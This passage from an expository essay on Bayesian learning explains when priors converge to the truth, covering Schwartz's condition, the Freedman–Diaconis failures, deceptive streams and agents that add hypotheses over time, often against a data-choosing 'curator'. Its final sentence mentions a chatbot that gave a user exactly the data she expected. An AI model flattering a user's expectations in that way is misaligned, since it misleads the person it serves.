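The share for a value k is the probability that a report equals k, given that it is at least k. The agent can therefore estimate each share separately, as it would the bias of a coin. If 25 of the first 100 reports are ones, it expects the first share to be 26/102. If 19 of the other 75 are twos, it expects the second to be 20/77. Both are close to 1/4, the true value of every share in this example. The agent's opinion about very large values cannot distort its opinion about small ones. The agent can also hold almost any opinion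 about the first thousand values, say, and start breaking the stick only after that.

Schwartz (1965), *On Bayes Procedures*, gives an example that shows why it matters how we measure closeness to the truth. An agent sees numbers drawn uniformly from an interval that starts at 0. The interval has length 1 if the parameter θ is exactly 1, and length 2/θ if θ is between 1 and 2. Suppose θ is 1 and the agent's prior is uniform from 1 to 2. Values of θ just above 1 imply an interval almost twice as long as the real one, so the data soon favor values just below 2, which imply an interval only slightly longer than the real one. After ten observations, the agent's posterior mean for θ is 1.83, and it tends to 2 as observations accumulate.

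Schwartz's condition therefore measures closeness by how well a distribution predicts the data. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the case of the filtered coin. If the true distribution is t, the prior must satisfy

P{ p : D(t ‖ p) < ε } > 0 for every ε > 0.

If the reports are independent draws from t, this is enough for the posterior to concentrate on distributions that give every value close to its true probability. Distributions with a divergence below ε fall behind the true one by less than ε nats per report on average, and any clearly different distribution falls behind faster. In the coin example, suppose the agent gave a one-in-a-million prior probability to distributions within 0.1 nats of the truth. These start about 14 nats behind the false distribution and gain at least 2.1 nats per report, so they would typically overtake it after about seven reports. The agent with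 the capped distributions has no such group, because every capped distribution gives probability zero to values that will eventually occur, which makes its divergence from the truth infinite.

The condition does not help against a curator who filters the reports, because t is then the distribution of the reports, not of the tosses.

### Failures with priors that statisticians had proposed

*On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) shows that a more natural prior than Freedman's contrived one can also keep an agent from finding the truth. An agent with a tail-free prior always finds the truth, but can fail to do so if it mixes that prior with a single fixed distribution. Such mixtures resemble priors that the physicist Harold Jeffreys suggested for testing hypotheses.

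This result is awkward for an agent that wants to guard against a curator, because reserving some probability for a particular suspicion was the most useful protection in earlier cases. The danger is that the tail-free part may converge on the truth only slowly, because it gives very low probabilities to values it has not yet seen, and the added distribution can then predict better. This danger does not arise where the original prior meets Schwartz's condition. The mixture then meets it too, because mixing only multiplies the original probabilities by a positive constant.

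Diaconis and Freedman found another failure in a common statistical problem. An agent wants to estimate a quantity from measurements whose errors are symmetric but have an unknown distribution. S. R. Dalal had suggested a Dirichlet prior, a widely used kind of tail-free prior, for the error distribution. Diaconis and Freedman centred this prior on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails.

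Suppose the true value is 0 and almost all the errors are close to −2 or 2. In the long run, the agent behaves almost as if the errors followed the Cauchy curve. It therefore favours the values that minimise the average of ln(1 + (X − θ)²), where X is a measurement and θ a possible true value. These are θ = ±√3, or about ±1.73. Each measurement near 2 multiplies the odds for 1.73 over −1.73 by about 14, and each one near −2 divides them by about 14. As the majority of measurements switches between those near 2 and those near −2, the agent becomes nearly certain of one wrong value and then of the other, for ever. The mean and the median of the measurements would both have approached 0. The agent would also have settled on 0 if the errors had become steadily rarer with distance from 0.

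Diaconis and Freedman accept that an agent with a truly definite prior should use it and need not worry about failures to which it gives probability zero. But statisticians often have only a rough opinion and choose a convenient, precise prior that fits it. The data soon outweigh such choices when there are few unknown quantities, but when there are very many, the details of the prior can outweigh any amount of data. Diaconis and Freedman recommend inventing data, calculating the posterior and changing the prior if the answer looks unreasonable. An agent that expects a curator to choose its data can run the same check on data the curator might show it.

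They also give committed Bayesians a reason to care whether a prior finds the truth. Under some continuity conditions, a prior finds the truth, whatever it is, if and only if every other agent is certain that its own forecasts will come to agree with the prior's. Unlike Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, this result does not require the agents to agree on what is impossible.

### When a curator writes the stream

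All these remedies assume that chance produces the data, but one guarantee does not need that assumption. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) considers agents that estimate the chances of a k-sided die and whose priors give enough probability to every reasonable set of chances. It shows that their posteriors concentrate near the observed proportions on every sequence of rolls. A curator cannot prevent this, but the guarantee covers only the proportions so far. On the stream of doubling runs, the agent with the flat prior tracked the observed proportions well but remained certain that they would settle.

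A coherent agent judging a hypothesis about the whole stream can fail on uncountably many streams even though a simple rule succeeds on every stream. Cory Juhl and Kevin Kelly described such an agent in 1994. The agent with the fair-coin prior can illustrate this kind of failure. Let H be the hypothesis that every digit in an even position is a zero. The rule is to answer "yes" until a one appears in an even position and "no" from then on. On every stream, the rule gives only finitely many wrong answers.

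The agent's prior has full support, but it gives H probability zero, because the chance that the first n even digits are all zeros is 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. So the agent stays certain that H is false whatever it sees. H is true on uncountably many streams, since the odd digits can be anything, and all of these streams are deceptive.

This failure is easy to repair. Suppose the agent moves 1 per cent of its prior to a source that always puts 0s in the even positions and tosses a fair coin for the others. Each 0 in an even position then doubles the odds for H. After seven of them, the probability of H is 0.56, and after 20 it is 0.9999. A single 1 in an even position reduces the probability to zero. The agent now converges to the truth about H on every stream.

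But it cannot make this repair for every question of the same kind. For each infinite sequence y, we can ask whether the digits in even positions spell out y, and a similar rule answers that question correctly on every stream. These hypotheses exclude one another and there are uncountably many of them, so any countably additive prior gives nearly all of them probability zero. A curator can pick a y whose hypothesis has probability zero, write its digits in the even positions, and fill the odd positions by tossing a fair coin. Even an agent whose prior has full support will then remain certain forever that the digits in even positions do not spell out y, although they do.

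The streams on which an agent is wrong can also form a comeagre set. Let G be the set of streams in which, for infinitely many n, the n digits after the nth are all zeros. Player 2 in the Banach–Mazur game can force the stream into G by adding enough zeros on every turn to double the string's length, so G is comeagre. Under the fair-coin prior, the chance that the n digits after the nth are all zeros is 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that this happens for at least one n from 20 onwards is at most 1 in 524,288, and it shrinks towards zero as the starting point increases, so G has probability zero.

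A different prior would not avoid this. As we saw with Belot's problem, every countably additive prior assigns probability zero to some comeagre set of streams, and an agent whose prior has full support is deceived on every stream in that set.

### Convergence without "probability 1"

Nielsen calls convergence deterministic when an agent's opinions are sure to settle, with no exceptional set of probability zero. The agent's probability for every event must approach some limit, though not necessarily the truth. He proves that this can happen only if the agent's probabilities never change too drastically, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any event with prior probability below δ has probability below ε at every later stage.

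Nielsen also proves that this condition is sufficient if later learning never changes the probabilities that earlier evidence fixed. The result covers agents that learn from unreliable reports as well as those that condition on facts they learn with certainty. For an agent that conditions, the condition reduces to the lower limit on prior probabilities discussed with the doubling runs. For example, if everything the agent learns had a prior probability of at least 1/100, conditioning can never make an event more than 100 times as probable as it was at the start.

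This condition is very demanding for infinite streams. Under a countably additive prior, the probabilities of a stream's longer and longer opening strings approach the probability of the stream itself. The agent's opinions as a whole therefore settle only if the stream has positive prior probability, and then they settle on the truth about everything. At most countably many streams have positive prior probability.

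If there were only countably many streams, an agent could give each of them positive probability and would learn the truth on all of them. The difficulty therefore depends on there being uncountably many. Even in the countable case, the evidence has to be true. In one of Nielsen's examples, the possibilities have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent is told that the first is false, then the second, then the third. If this continues forever, its opinions never settle. But a curator could do this only by lying, because one of the possibilities is true and the curator would eventually have to deny it.

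### Adding hypotheses as the data arrive

If no prior can contain every hypothesis, an agent might instead add new ones over time, as Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded agents do. (These agents are unrelated to Belot's open-minded priors.) They keep the full guarantee of agreement with the true hypothesis if they add only finitely many hypotheses.

Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an endless supply of false hypotheses can mislead the agent even if they share a limited amount of prior probability. Suppose a coin is fair, the true hypothesis is already on the list, and one eighth of the prior remains for later additions. The tenth new hypothesis gets only 1/1024 of that eighth. But in the simplest version of their example, it dominates the agent's next forecast if at least 15 tosses have passed since the previous addition. Each later hypothesis needs a gap only one toss longer than the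 one before it.

Their own version restores the following guarantee. If the true hypothesis joins the list at some point, then with probability 1 according to that hypothesis, the agent's probability for the next digit converges to the true one. It depends on these conditions:

- The true hypothesis must join the list after finitely many digits and receive a positive prior.
- All new hypotheses must take their priors from a fixed, limited reserve.
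- The agent must treat each new hypothesis as having predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent itself did.
- Some rule must determine which hypotheses arrive, and with what probabilities, after each possible string of digits. The agent need not know the rule.

A short argument shows why the reserve matters. Suppose the agent gives the true hypothesis H* a probability of 0.5 when it arrives, and later hypotheses take 2 per cent of the agent's current probability, then 1 per cent, then half a per cent and so on. Together they reduce the share of H* by a factor of no less than 0.96. Apart from these reductions, its share changes only through conditioning, so after a further string of digits it is at least

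0.5 × 0.96 × H*(string) / A(string),

where H*(string) is the probability that H* gave the string and A(string) is the product of the agent's own forecasts for its digits. No share can exceed 1, so A(string) is always at least 0.48 times H*(string). The agent's forecasts can never fall further behind those of H* than this, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem then implies that they converge to them. If new hypotheses got credit for past data, they could take a large share each time, and no such lower limit would exist.

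The guarantee covers only the agent's predictions of the next digit. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that its opinions about the entire future also converge to those of the true hypothesis, but they have not proved it, so the guarantee does not yet cover hypotheses such as "the frequency of ones will settle". The set of streams on which the agent fails also depends on the rule by which new hypotheses arrive. Sterkenburg and de Heide argue that this is unavoidable, because even an ordinary Bayesian agent fails on a set of streams that depends on the other hypotheses and their priors.

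A curator can prevent the first condition from ever being met by always writing the digit that the agent considers less probable, the same rule that ruined the forecasters' calibration. The agent then never gives the digit that appears next a probability above one half. If anyone had proposed the hypothesis that predicts exactly this stream, then under the guarantee, those probabilities would approach 1. So nobody ever proposes that hypothesis, however many others join the list.

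Adding hypotheses helps against a less capable curator, but somebody has to notice that the old ones are failing. Sterkenburg and de Heide leave open when an agent should look for new hypotheses, but suggest that a formal test of its current model could decide this. Such a test would have helped the policymaker who received 17 unfavourable studies, but not the user whose chatbot gave her exactly the data she expected.
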